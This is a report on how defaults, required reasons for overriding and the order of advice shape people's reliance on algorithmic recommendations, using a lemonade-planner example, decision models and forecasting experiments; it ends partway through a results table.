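# Defaults, required reasons and the order of advice in the use of algorithmic recommendations

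## How defaults, required reasons and advice order influence a decision

Many organisations let an algorithm advise a person who makes the final decision. Forecasting software proposes to a planner how much stock to order, a hospital system proposes a dose to a doctor, and a court tool proposes release or detention to a judge. A recommendation here means a proposed action or value, not a risk score alone, which is only a prediction. In medicine, *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) observes that the clinician remains the final decision maker in most deployments, so the practical question is how the system's design changes the clinician's reliance on it. Much of that design concerns what happens if the person does nothing, how hard it is to disagree, and whether the advice comes before or after the person's own judgement.

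In an invented example, a demand planner at a drinks wholesaler manages four hundred products. Her software forecasts sales of 1,200 crates of lemonade next week and proposes ordering that many. She has heard about a street festival that is missing from the software's data, so she would order 1,500.

If the recommendation is the default, the order form already contains 1,200 and goes to the supplier at noon unless she changes it. On a busy morning she may never open that line. If a reason is required, she can order 1,200 without explanation, but if she types 1,500, a box opens where she must explain why, and her manager reads the entries at the end of the month. Clinical papers call this rule accountable justification. In judgement-first order, she studies the sales history and enters 1,500 before she sees the software's figure, and then she may revise her own or keep it. In the more common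 advice-first order, she sees 1,200 from the start.

The forecast and the rumour are the same each time, yet the wholesaler may end up with different amounts of lemonade. Whether that is good depends on the festival, which the screen's designer knows nothing about.

### Algorithm aversion

The case for defaults and required reasons starts from a finding that people often reject good advice from machines. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, as the tendency to discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it err, even when it still outperforms the available human alternative. People do this even when they know that the algorithm is more accurate and ignoring it leaves them worse off, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), and domain experts are often more prone to it than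 others.

The tendency is far from universal. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described algorithm appreciation, in which lay people give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of consumer experiments and found a modest average aversion, d = −0.21. (Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a separate synthesis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer the machine when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment.

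*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists giving users control over the algorithm's outputs as one remedy. Users can then override the algorithm, and some of their overrides will be bad. Defaults and required reasons are ways to reduce the number of overrides without removing the right to make them. Having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's advice addresses the opposite worry, that they defer to the algorithm when they know better.

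### Degrees of default

Designers can push a recommendation gently or hard. The table follows the planner through five settings.

| Setting | What the planner meets | If she does nothing | What ordering 1,500 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | An empty field and a button that reveals the forecast | No order | Typing 1,500, perhaps without ever seeing the advice |
| Advice displayed | An empty field with 1,200 beside it | No order | Typing 1,500 |
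| Advice pre-selected | A field containing 1,200 and a "confirm" button | No order until she confirms | Replacing the number, then confirming |
| Timed veto | A notice that an order for 1,200 leaves at noon | 1,200 crates | Acting before noon |
| Hard stop | A screen that blocks any quantity far from 1,200 | No order | Getting an exception from a manager |

Only the timed veto makes the recommendation a default in the strict sense, meaning that it takes effect if the person does nothing. Researchers also call a pre-selected option a default, which is reasonable when accepting it takes one click, but the difference can matter. If a clinic books every patient a flu-jab appointment "by default", a patient who does nothing still goes unvaccinated. The hard stop is an extreme form of override cost, this report's term for everything that makes disagreeing harder than agreeing, including clicks,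 writing, time and exposure to blame. Advice on request is one of the gentler designs. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) classes it as a form of "cognitive forcing", a family of designs meant to make people think before they rely on the machine. Another design in this family withholds the advice for 30 seconds.

People may be more likely to accept a recommended option when it is pre-selected as well as labelled. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024) paid online participants to choose between two options a hundred times. At the outset, a little over 70 per cent took an option that was only labelled "recommended default for most users", compared with 90 per cent when the computer had also pre-selected it. The two figures come from separate experiments with different participants, so the difference is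 only indicative.

### Right and wrong, followed and overridden

Acceptance is easy to count. Its value depends on whether the recommendation was right.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Good decision | Harmful override (under-reliance) |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Bad decision (over-reliance) | Helpful override |

An override is helpful if it leads to a better outcome than following the recommendation would have, and harmful if it leads to a worse one. Over-reliance means following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. The table is exact when there are only two options, but it needs more care when the decision is about a quantity. For example, if the festival raises demand to 1,500 and the planner has cut the order to 1,000, she has overridden a wrong recommendation and still made the outcome worse.

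Suppose now that an algorithm is right in 70 of 100 two-option cases, and that a firm tries two new designs.

| | Old screen | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 70) | 50 | 62 | 53 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 30) | 20 | 17 | 8 |
| Share of advice followed | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Good decisions | 70 | 79 | 61 |

Both designs raise compliance with the advice by 15 percentage points, but design X produces a net gain of nine good decisions and design Y a net loss of nine. If a design prevents *h* harmful overrides and *g* helpful ones, the number of recommendations followed rises by *h* + *g*, while the number of good decisions changes by *h* − *g*. A rise in compliance therefore doesn't show whether decisions got better or worse. The stakes also matter, since one helpful override of a lethal dose can outweigh a great many harmful overrides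 that waste a few minutes each.

Filling in the four cells requires knowing the right answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* notes that much of the research on reliance assumes this answer is known. The paper studies selective college admissions and examines only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant.

Helpful overrides usually come from knowledge that the algorithm lacks. A randomised trial of algorithm-assisted advising at Georgia State University, which the same paper cites, estimated that advisers had plausibly used such knowledge to target roughly two-thirds of their interventions. But Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose work *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) summarises, found that people rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is worth more, and too little when it is worth less. Reducing one of these errors can increase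 the other. When Le and colleagues asked lay people to place houses in a low, medium or high price band, hiding the algorithm's answer and showing the evidence for and against each band reduced over-reliance but slightly increased under-reliance, compared with giving a recommendation and an explanation.

### Psychological routes

A planner with four hundred lines to clear may leave 1,200 in the field only because that takes no work. The pre-filled number may also become the status quo, so that she sees 1,500 as a departure from it and gives the possible losses from departing more weight than the possible gains. Or she may read the number as an endorsement, a sign that somebody at the company, presumably with reasons, wants her to order 1,200.

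In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these routes, which they called ease, endowment and endorsement. Two trained raters scored how strongly the design of each existing default experiment was likely to trigger each route. Defaults that scored higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, by about 0.3 standard deviations per scale point, while ease scores had no detectable relationship with effect size.

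Effort may still matter despite this result. The scores were noisy, and, as Jachimowicz and colleagues stress, the experiments hardly varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. Requiring a reason makes opting out harder in the same way, so the null result for ease has little bearing on it.

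Endorsement depends on trust in whoever set the default. In a study cited by the same meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer's intentions. A planner who remembers last month's bad forecast, or suspects that head office wants lower stock whatever the consequences, has reason to discount a pre-filled number. Defaults can even provoke refusal. In one survey, fewer parents consented to a school vaccination for their sons when consent was the default, perhaps because refusing had become a way to object to a mandate.

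Required reasons work partly because writing them takes time and effort, and partly because they make the writer accountable to a reader. Knowing that her manager will read the entry, the planner may look up the festival's date before she types, which would weed out careless overrides. But she may also drop a sound hunch because she cannot put it into words. The rule then favours overrides that are easy to defend, which may not be the correct ones. She also has to justify only her overrides, so a wrong one leaves her own words on file, whereas she can point to the software if she follows it and the shops run out. Formal models of override cost address whether the overrides that remain are the better ones.

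Anchoring is the habit of giving too much weight to whatever came first. For example, a planner who would have estimated 1,500 sees a forecast of 1,200 and settles on 1,300. Some movement towards the forecast is sensible, because the forecast contains information, and only the excess is a bias. Records of overrides don't reveal this effect, because the log lists 1,300 as a disagreement without showing that her adjustment to the forecast shrank from 300 to 100. Judgement-first order protects her first estimate from the software's number. This preserves independent scrutiny, which could expose the algorithm's error because it doesn't start from the algorithm's answer. However, experiments suggest that people who have committed themselves to an estimate may also neglect good advice.

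### How large default effects are

Most of the evidence on defaults comes from settings without algorithms, such as pensions, organ donation and green electricity. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons with 73,675 participants and found that people chose an option much more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in (d = 0.68). In studies of yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a significant positive effect, ten showing no significant effect and two showing a significant negative one.

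These figures probably overstate the effect of pre-filling a field that used to be empty, because they compare opting out with opting in and so combine the effects of two opposite defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82 per cent agreed to donate when donation was the default, 42 per cent when refusal was the default, and 79 per cent when there was no default. The donation default therefore raised agreement by three points more than having no default. In the paper's own experiments, the advantage of a default was larger when people had little time and trivial or absent when they had more. This is some reason to expect stronger effects on a planner who has seconds per product than on a doctor who has half an hour.

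A larger synthesis, *The effectiveness of nudging* by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), set off a dispute about whether the published evidence is reliable. It covered all kinds of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, reports that the 447 effects in the corrected version averaged d = 0.43. Defaults were among the strongest techniques, at 0.62 in the original version. But studies with positive results are more likely to be published. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the overall average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence did not favour either an effect or no effect. Restricting the analysis to each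 study's most precise result raised that estimate to 0.23 and tilted the evidence towards an effect.

Newer estimates of the effect of nudges still differ widely. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports a 2025 synthesis of 14 meta-analyses by Hu and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.27 that dropped to about zero after a correction for small-study effects. Structure nudges again had the largest estimate, 0.40, but did not differ reliably from the other types. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and similar measures and found a corrected mean of 0.063. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the near-zero averages because the correction models assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean, which implies many unpublished negative effects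 that may not exist. Its reanalysis used only positive results, adjusted them for selection, and estimated an effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

An average over portion sizes, reminder letters and pension enrolment does seem a poor guide to any one of them. A well-known comparison by DellaVigna and Linos has the same limitation. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* recounts their finding that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 in trials by two government units. They left changes of default out of their sample, so the drop may not apply to defaults. Evidence on professionals is also hard to generalise from. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their care. The odds of a conversation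 roughly quadrupled, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from a sharp fall to a 47-fold rise, and none of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

Nearly all these studies measure take-up, the share of advice followed, and most observe each person choosing only once. A planner uses the same software every week and sees the results. Roth and colleagues gave participants this kind of feedback over a hundred rounds. Where the recommended option always paid slightly more, participants accepted it 88 to 89 per cent of the time. In another condition, the alternative paid one point more in nine rounds out of ten and ten points less in the tenth, so the recommendation was still better on average, by 0.1 points a round. Acceptance there fell to about a third, even when the computer had pre-selected the recommended option. Roth and colleagues suggest that people rely on a handful of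 remembered rounds. A sample of five past rounds contains no large loss 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and the recommendation then looks like a mistake. The reversal may depend on their set-up, in which the options swapped places at random and only the label distinguished them. If the positions were fixed, their model predicts that the default would still slightly increase the share of safe choices after a hundred rounds, from 40 to 46 per cent.

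## What a cost on disagreeing should do, in theory

An override cost makes people disagree less often. Whether their decisions improve depends on which overrides disappear.

Suppose the planner believes that changing an order would improve the outcome by *g*. (Here *g* is a believed gain, not a number of overrides.) Disagreeing costs her *c*, in the same units, so she overrides when *g* is greater than *c*. If disagreeing were free, she would override whenever *g* was above zero. The cost therefore deters the overrides with *g* between 0 and *c*, which she expects to bring only a small gain.

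If her beliefs are accurate, the overrides that she expects to gain 10 do gain 10 on average, even though some turn out badly. Every override that the cost deters then has a positive expected gain, so the cost can only make decisions worse.

A cost can improve decisions only if some of the overrides she believes in do harm on average. Suppose she overrates her overrides, and the true gain is on average 20 less than she believes. Overrides with *g* between 0 and 20 are then harmful on average. A cost of 20 deters exactly those, and a higher cost also deters helpful ones. If she instead believes each gain is twice its true size, an override that she values at 20 is really worth 10, and deterring it is a loss.

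People do seem to make this kind of mistake. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described giving fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, although they could have matched it by copying its answer.

### A thousand invented cases

The figures below are invented. An algorithm advises on 1,000 cases, each with two options. At first it is right in 850 of them, and later in only 700, perhaps because customers' habits have changed.

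| | 850 right, free overriding | 850 right, costly overriding | 700 right, free overriding | 700 right, costly overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations fixed | 80 | 55 | 140 | 75 |
| Right recommendations spoilt | 120 | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Total overrides | 200 | 90 | 200 | 90 |
| Good decisions | 810 | 870 | 780 | 760 |

While the algorithm is good, people who can override it freely make 810 good decisions, compared with 850 if they always follow it. The cost prevents 85 harmful overrides and 25 helpful ones, so the people and the algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone. After the algorithm slips, the same cost prevents 45 harmful overrides and 65 helpful ones, for a net loss of 20 good decisions.

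As with designs X and Y, the number of overrides in the log doesn't distinguish the two situations, since it falls from 200 to 90 in both. Checking whether the remaining overrides were correct wouldn't help much either, because their success rate rises in both cases, from 40 to 61 per cent with the good algorithm and from 70 to 83 per cent with the bad one, and the log doesn't include the 65 corrections that people failed to make. Goodwin's experiments with forecasters examine whether a real reason box filters overrides as well as the one in the first half of the table.

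### Whether anyone looks

The planner in this model already has an opinion about each order. With four hundred products, she must first decide whether to form one. Let *k* be the effort of checking a recommendation, *q* the chance that checking finds an error worth fixing, and *G* the gain from fixing it. She pays the override cost only if she finds something, so checking is worthwhile when

*q*(*G* − *c*) > *k*.

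If *q* = 0.1, *G* = 100 and *k* = 5, then at an override cost of 40 the expected return from checking is 0.1 × 60 = 6. This exceeds the effort of 5, so she checks. At a cost of 60 the return is only 4, so she doesn't. She would still fix an error worth 100 if someone pointed it out, since 100 is more than 60, but she no longer looks for one. A cost that seems to deter only minor corrections can therefore leave large errors uncorrected. She stops checking when the override cost *c* rises above *G* − *k*/*q*, which is 50 here.

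Better algorithms make this problem worse because they lower *q*. Once checking finds an error in only one case in twenty, the switching point is zero, and she has no reason to check even if disagreeing is free. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), which extends work by Bastani and Cachon, proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people working on the task grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. In the planner's case, if disagreeing is free, the reward for catching an error must exceed 500 when checking finds one in a hundred cases, and 5,000 when it finds one in a thousand.

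The wording of the advice may also determine which cases get a second look. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a reviewer who faces a start-up cost to open a case. The algorithm's provider shares the losses from wrong decisions. With this cost, the provider does best by targeting its advice at the beliefs at which the reviewer starts or stops looking, and giving up finer distinctions between risks.

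One way to restore the incentive to check is to make agreeing take effort too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a documented reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If *a* is the effort of agreeing, checking is worthwhile when *q*(*G* − *c* + *a*) > *k*, and *a* and *c* cancel out when they are equal. At *c* = *a* = 60, the return on checking is back to 10, and the planner checks again. But she would have to write a reason for every order she leaves alone, and she could do so by typing "looks fine" in two seconds. The same text proposes auditing a sample of agreements, which could catch some of these empty reasons.

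Another option is to pay people for thinking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or makes an effort to work out her own. She accepts unless her chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the effort divided by the stakes, where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Higher stakes therefore shrink the margin she needs. If the reward and the penalty are 5 each and the effort is 1, the margin is ten percentage points, so she accepts the answer of an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time even though she would be right 78 per cent of the time herself.

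Their experiment gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on screen. One group earned six pence per correct label. A second earned three, plus a bonus of three for any correct label they worked out themselves. The third also earned three, but the bonus for working out a label was six and applied only where the AI was unsure. Participants accepted the AI's label without attempting their own in 51 per cent of cases in the first group, 13 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Accuracy was similar across the groups, at 64.3, 63.2 and 65.3 per cent. Many people in the second group collected the bonus by appearing to solve the photograph themselves and then entering the AI's label.

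The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's label. The accuracy differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is ordinarily too small to distinguish from chance with sixty people per group, although Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant after weighting the data. On the photographs where people usually beat the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50 to 57 per cent, while the uniform bonus slightly lowered it.

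### Fear of being wrong against advice

So far, the override cost has been the same whether the planner turns out to be right or wrong. Blame, however, falls mainly on overrides that go badly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a person who fears making such an override. One of its examples is a judge who must decide, with an algorithm's advice, whether to release or detain a defendant before trial.

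The judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. The judge hears the recommendation, interprets it correctly, and combines it with what she has seen in court to estimate the risk *p* that the defendant will offend or fail to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless detention is a loss of 1 and a bad release is a loss of 3. Release then has an expected loss of 3*p*, and detention has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/4, so a judge who cares only about these losses releases anyone whose risk is 25 per cent or less. The recommendation can change her estimate of the risk, but it gives her no reason to change that cut-off.

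McLaughlin and Spiess then add an extra loss for mistakes made against the recommendation. This loss may come from institutions, for instance if a bad outcome after an override triggers an audit or a lawsuit. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky is relevant to how much such blame matters to judges. The loss may also come from loss aversion. The judge compares what happened with what would have happened had she followed the advice, and she feels a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size.

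If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a bad release against advice to detain feels like 6 instead of 3, and a needless detention against advice to release feels like 2 instead of 1. Her cut-off falls to a risk of about 14 per cent after advice to detain, where 6*p* = 1 − *p*, and rises to 40 per cent after advice to release. If she puts a defendant's risk at 20 per cent after taking the advice to detain into account, release has an expected loss of 0.6 and detention 0.8, before the extra weighting. She still detains him, because his risk is above the lowered cut-off.

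This is over-responsiveness. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra loss grows, people follow the recommendation at least as often as before, and the outcome never improves by the designer's standard and may get worse. In the limit, the judge departs from the advice only when she is certain. Giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none if she strongly fears the extra loss and the algorithm has much less information than she does. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases, because a judge who is sure of the answer isn't afraid of making a mistake.

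Paperwork lacks that last property. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, if the extra loss is replaced with a fixed penalty for any deviation, people may follow a recommendation they know is wrong. With the numbers above, a judge who faces a penalty of more than 1 for contradicting advice to detain would detain a defendant she knew to be harmless. A required reason imposes both kinds of penalty, because writing it takes the same time whoever turns out to be right, while the manager's displeasure probably falls mostly on deviations that turn out badly. This seems a reason to keep the form short and rely more on later review, at least if reviewers can tell a bad decision from bad luck.

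These results depend on the judge reading the recommendation correctly and agreeing with the designer about how bad each error is. They closely resemble the accurate-beliefs case in the threshold model, where a cost on disagreeing cannot help either. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the judge's priorities differ from the designer's, pressure to comply may improve decisions by the designer's standard, though it still keeps her from using some of what she knows.

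Their remedies change the advice without trying to reduce the judge's fears. If she is reluctant to contradict advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend release in some cases where it would otherwise have recommended detention. (The proof covers small amounts of fear and needs some regularity conditions.) Even without fear, the best advice differs from the decision the algorithm would make alone, because the judge will add her own information. In one of the paper's examples, the judge and the algorithm hold independent and equally important halves of the evidence, and wrongly releasing someone is three times as bad as wrongly detaining them. Acting alone, the algorithm should detain anyone who scores above 0.25, but as an adviser it should recommend detention only above 0.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, also study how recommendations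 should change when people follow them only some of the time.

The algorithm could also give a neutral "don't know", which shows the judge that the case is borderline and leaves no advice to contradict. For tools that show a risk score and let the reader infer the recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range. This can help a judge who has an extra fear of going against advice, because a score just over the line is weak evidence about which action is better but still makes one of them feel dangerous. Without that fear, the judge would only be worse off for losing the information.

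### Advice that people should sometimes reject

In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) classify how people respond to advice without assuming why they follow it. A manager deciding whether to hire someone may hear "hire", "don't hire" or nothing. She can hire or reject in each case, so there are eight possible patterns of response. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out the perverse ones, such as rejecting a candidate because the algorithm recommended him. The remaining patterns differ only in her active decision, which is what she does when she gets no recommendation, and in whether she complies when she gets one.

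A recommendation changes the outcome only if the decision-maker follows it and would otherwise have chosen differently. An override cost leads some people to follow advice they would have ignored. This helps where their own decisions would have been worse than the recommendation and hurts where they would have been better. The algorithm's accuracy over all cases isn't enough to tell which is more common.

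McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea on 1,083 online participants, each of whom made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm was given only a personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of those in sales and 40 per cent of those in communications. Someone who used either the role or the personality type perfectly would get 76 per cent of decisions right. Participants earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was right, and they got no feedback during the task.

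| Algorithm | Its advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Reject A, hire the rest | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Triage | Reject A, hire D and E, silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E, hire the rest | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary triage | Reject A and E, hire D, silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The predictive algorithm gave the best advice for someone who would always follow it. Its users overrode about a fifth of its recommendations and did as well as if they had followed them all, so their helpful and harmful overrides roughly cancelled out. The complementary algorithm left engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. It therefore recommended rejecting engineers of type E, all of whom were good, and gave better advice about everyone else. Participants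 mostly overrode it where they should have, and they made more correct decisions than they or the algorithm could have made alone. A charge for disagreeing would probably have done serious damage, because the design depended on people rejecting some of the advice.

The setting was unusually favourable, since participants could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool and a description of their algorithm, and the designers knew exactly what each side could see. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who passed. A perfectly rational user of the complementary triage algorithm would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made about five, and did no better than with the simpler complementary design.

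Designers seldom know what their users know. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that designers study decisions made without advice, and send a recommendation only where people were wrong so often that the opposite choice would have been better on average. The guarantee behind this rule assumes that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right.

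### A constant weight on the algorithm's number

Research on numerical forecasts gives some reason to doubt that assumption. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in view. Participants tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. The paper calls this naive advice weighting. It accounts for the mismatch mentioned earlier, in which people rely on the algorithm most heavily in the wrong cases. It also raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

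Suppose the lemonade planner orders the average of the software's forecast and her own. In the festival week the software forecasts 1,200 crates and she correctly expects 1,500, so she orders 1,350, which is 150 too few. In an ordinary week the software correctly forecasts 1,200, but she has a vague feeling that 1,000 would be enough, so she orders 1,100, which is 100 too few.

Now head office adds a uniform override cost, and she responds by giving her own figure only a quarter of the weight. The error in an ordinary week falls from 100 crates to 50, but the error in a festival week, the kind the company keeps a planner for, rises from 150 to 225. If every crate matters equally, the override cost is worthwhile as long as fewer than 40 per cent of weeks have a festival.

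A fixed charge might instead make her drop small changes and keep large ones. In the threshold model this removed the least valuable overrides, because a larger believed gain meant a larger real one. But with constant weights, the size of her change depends only on how far her guess is from the forecast, so she would keep a large change based on a wild hunch and drop a well-founded correction of 40 crates.

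Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how often people take the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare those people's results with those of an ideally rational person who takes it equally often. The shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following and overriding the AI in the wrong cases. Reliance loss is what even the rational person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely. A uniform override cost acts directly on reliance loss. It reduces discrimination loss only if people's confidence is a good guide to when they are right, or if the cost makes them think.

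Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong got better results by helping people judge when to depart from the algorithm. Showing participants which factors the algorithm used, without explaining how it combined them, cut prediction error by 25 per cent. Another experiment steered people away from averaging their own figure with the algorithm's and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from it. Error fell by 34 per cent. A reason box could have a similar effect if the planner had to enter what she knows that the forecast leaves out. She might then notice that she has nothing to enter in the ordinary week, though she would in the festival week.

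## Forecasting experiments with defaults and required reasons

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) tested a simple version of this reason box on people forecasting sales with statistical software. Such software continues regular patterns well, such as a rise every December, but it can't foresee a price promotion that marketing arranged last week. Ideally, a forecaster would accept the software's figure in ordinary months and add the effect of a special event when one is coming. Earlier research had found that people instead altered reliable forecasts needlessly and ignored the software's figure when it would have been an ideal baseline to adjust.

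Goodwin tried three remedies. In the first, the statistical forecast was the default and stood unless the participant explicitly asked to change it. In the second, participants had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they were asked for an adjustment ("plus 300") instead of a new total, which ought to keep their attention on the statistical forecast. The default and the required reason both made the final forecasts more accurate. Asking for adjustments was less successful, perhaps because disagreeing with the forecast was as easy as before.

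Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, give some of the numbers. Goodwin had 48 participants. Without special instructions they changed 85 per cent of the forecasts, and the median error of the results was 10 per cent, meaning that half of them missed by more than that. When participants had to pick a reason from a list, they changed only 35 per cent, and the median error fell to 3.6 per cent. The untouched statistical forecasts had a median error of 2.8 per cent, so leaving everything alone would have done slightly better still. (Armstrong et al. (2015), the published version of the same paper, describes both sets of adjusted forecasts as 2.8 per cent less accurate than the untouched ones. That must be a slip, since their errors were so different.)

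A median is a poor guide to special events, though. If one month in five has a promotion, a forecaster could cut the error in all of those months from 40 per cent to 5 without changing the median. Requiring a reason clearly prevented a lot of harm in typical months, but these figures don't show whether forecasters still made the useful changes.

*The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003), a later summary, reports that having to request a change made damaging adjustments significantly rarer, and that having to click on a reason as well made them rarer again. Neither step deterred people from adjusting when a change was clearly needed. This is a better result than in the thousand invented cases, where making overrides harder also prevented some helpful ones. However, it may not apply to the lemonade planner, who has only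 heard a rumour about a festival, which is a less obvious reason to change a forecast than an announced promotion.

Advice to forecasters goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Armstrong and colleagues credit their rule against unstructured adjustments with a 72 per cent cut in error, but that figure comes from Goodwin's experiment alone (a fall from 10 to 2.8). OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook, also tells forecasters to document and justify their changes, and *Against your better judgment?*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, recommends that they do so in writing. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) found that 69 per cent of surveyed companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

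### A ban on small changes

In company records, Fildes and Goodwin found that large adjustments tended to improve forecasts, while small ones mostly wasted time and sometimes made forecasts worse. One food manufacturer was adjusting 91 per cent of its forecasts. If small adjustments are useless, a system that blocks them should save effort without making forecasts less accurate.

Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, ran a forecasting experiment with 130 business students in Sydney. Each student played the role of a manufacturer's forecaster and predicted demand for one product over 41 successive months, with two and a half years of past demand and the software's forecast on the screen. In nine of the months a supermarket ran a promotion, which the software's forecast did not account for. A message board announced the promotion and gave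 the estimated effects of similar ones in the past. In seven other months the board carried rumours and hunches, such as a sales manager's gut feeling that sales would be a little better than expected. Some of these messages contradicted each other, and those that pointed in one direction were right only 62.5 per cent of the time. The other 25 months were uneventful.

The control group could adjust the forecasts freely. For the ban group, the system rejected any change of 31 units or less, or 51 or less if the product's demand was very erratic, and showed a message saying that it permitted adjustments only for major factors. The student could then enter a larger change or accept the forecast. Goodwin and colleagues set these limits low enough to allow almost any adjustment that a promotion would justify. The ban was a hard stop that blocked figures close to the recommendation instead of figures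 far from it.

Students in the remaining group could also change any forecast, but were advised when to do so. If they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, they saw a warning that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left the forecast alone in a promotion month, they saw advice to consider a change. To reject the advice, they had to press a button confirming their original decision.

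The demand was simulated, so Goodwin and colleagues knew what it would have been each month without random noise. They call this figure the signal, and the errors below are measured against it.

| Average error | Control | Small changes banned | Advice given | Software's forecast, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful months (25) | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Rumour months (7) | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% | 22.4% |
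| Promotion months (9) | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| All months | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 22.4% |

Over all 41 months, the untouched forecast was more accurate than every group of students. In promotion months, the control group cut the software's error from 30.2 to 22.7 per cent, but their changes in the other 32 months added more error than they had removed. Someone who matched the control group in promotion months and left the forecast alone in the rest would have had an average error of 20.8 per cent, lower than that of the students or the software. Ideally, any added effort required to override the forecast would push people towards that pattern.

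The ban had the opposite effect. It raised the error in all three kinds of month, and in promotion months it removed most of what the students had contributed. The next table shows what happened to the changes themselves, and is calculated mainly from the percentages that Goodwin and colleagues report for each decision.

| | Control | Small changes banned | Advice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed in promotion months | 76% | 61% | 88% |
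| Forecasts changed in other months | 28% | 20% | 22% |
| Average size of a change | 23% | 31% | 17% |
| Changes that improved the forecast, per 100 forecasts | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| Changes that did not, per 100 forecasts | 19 | 17 | 17 |

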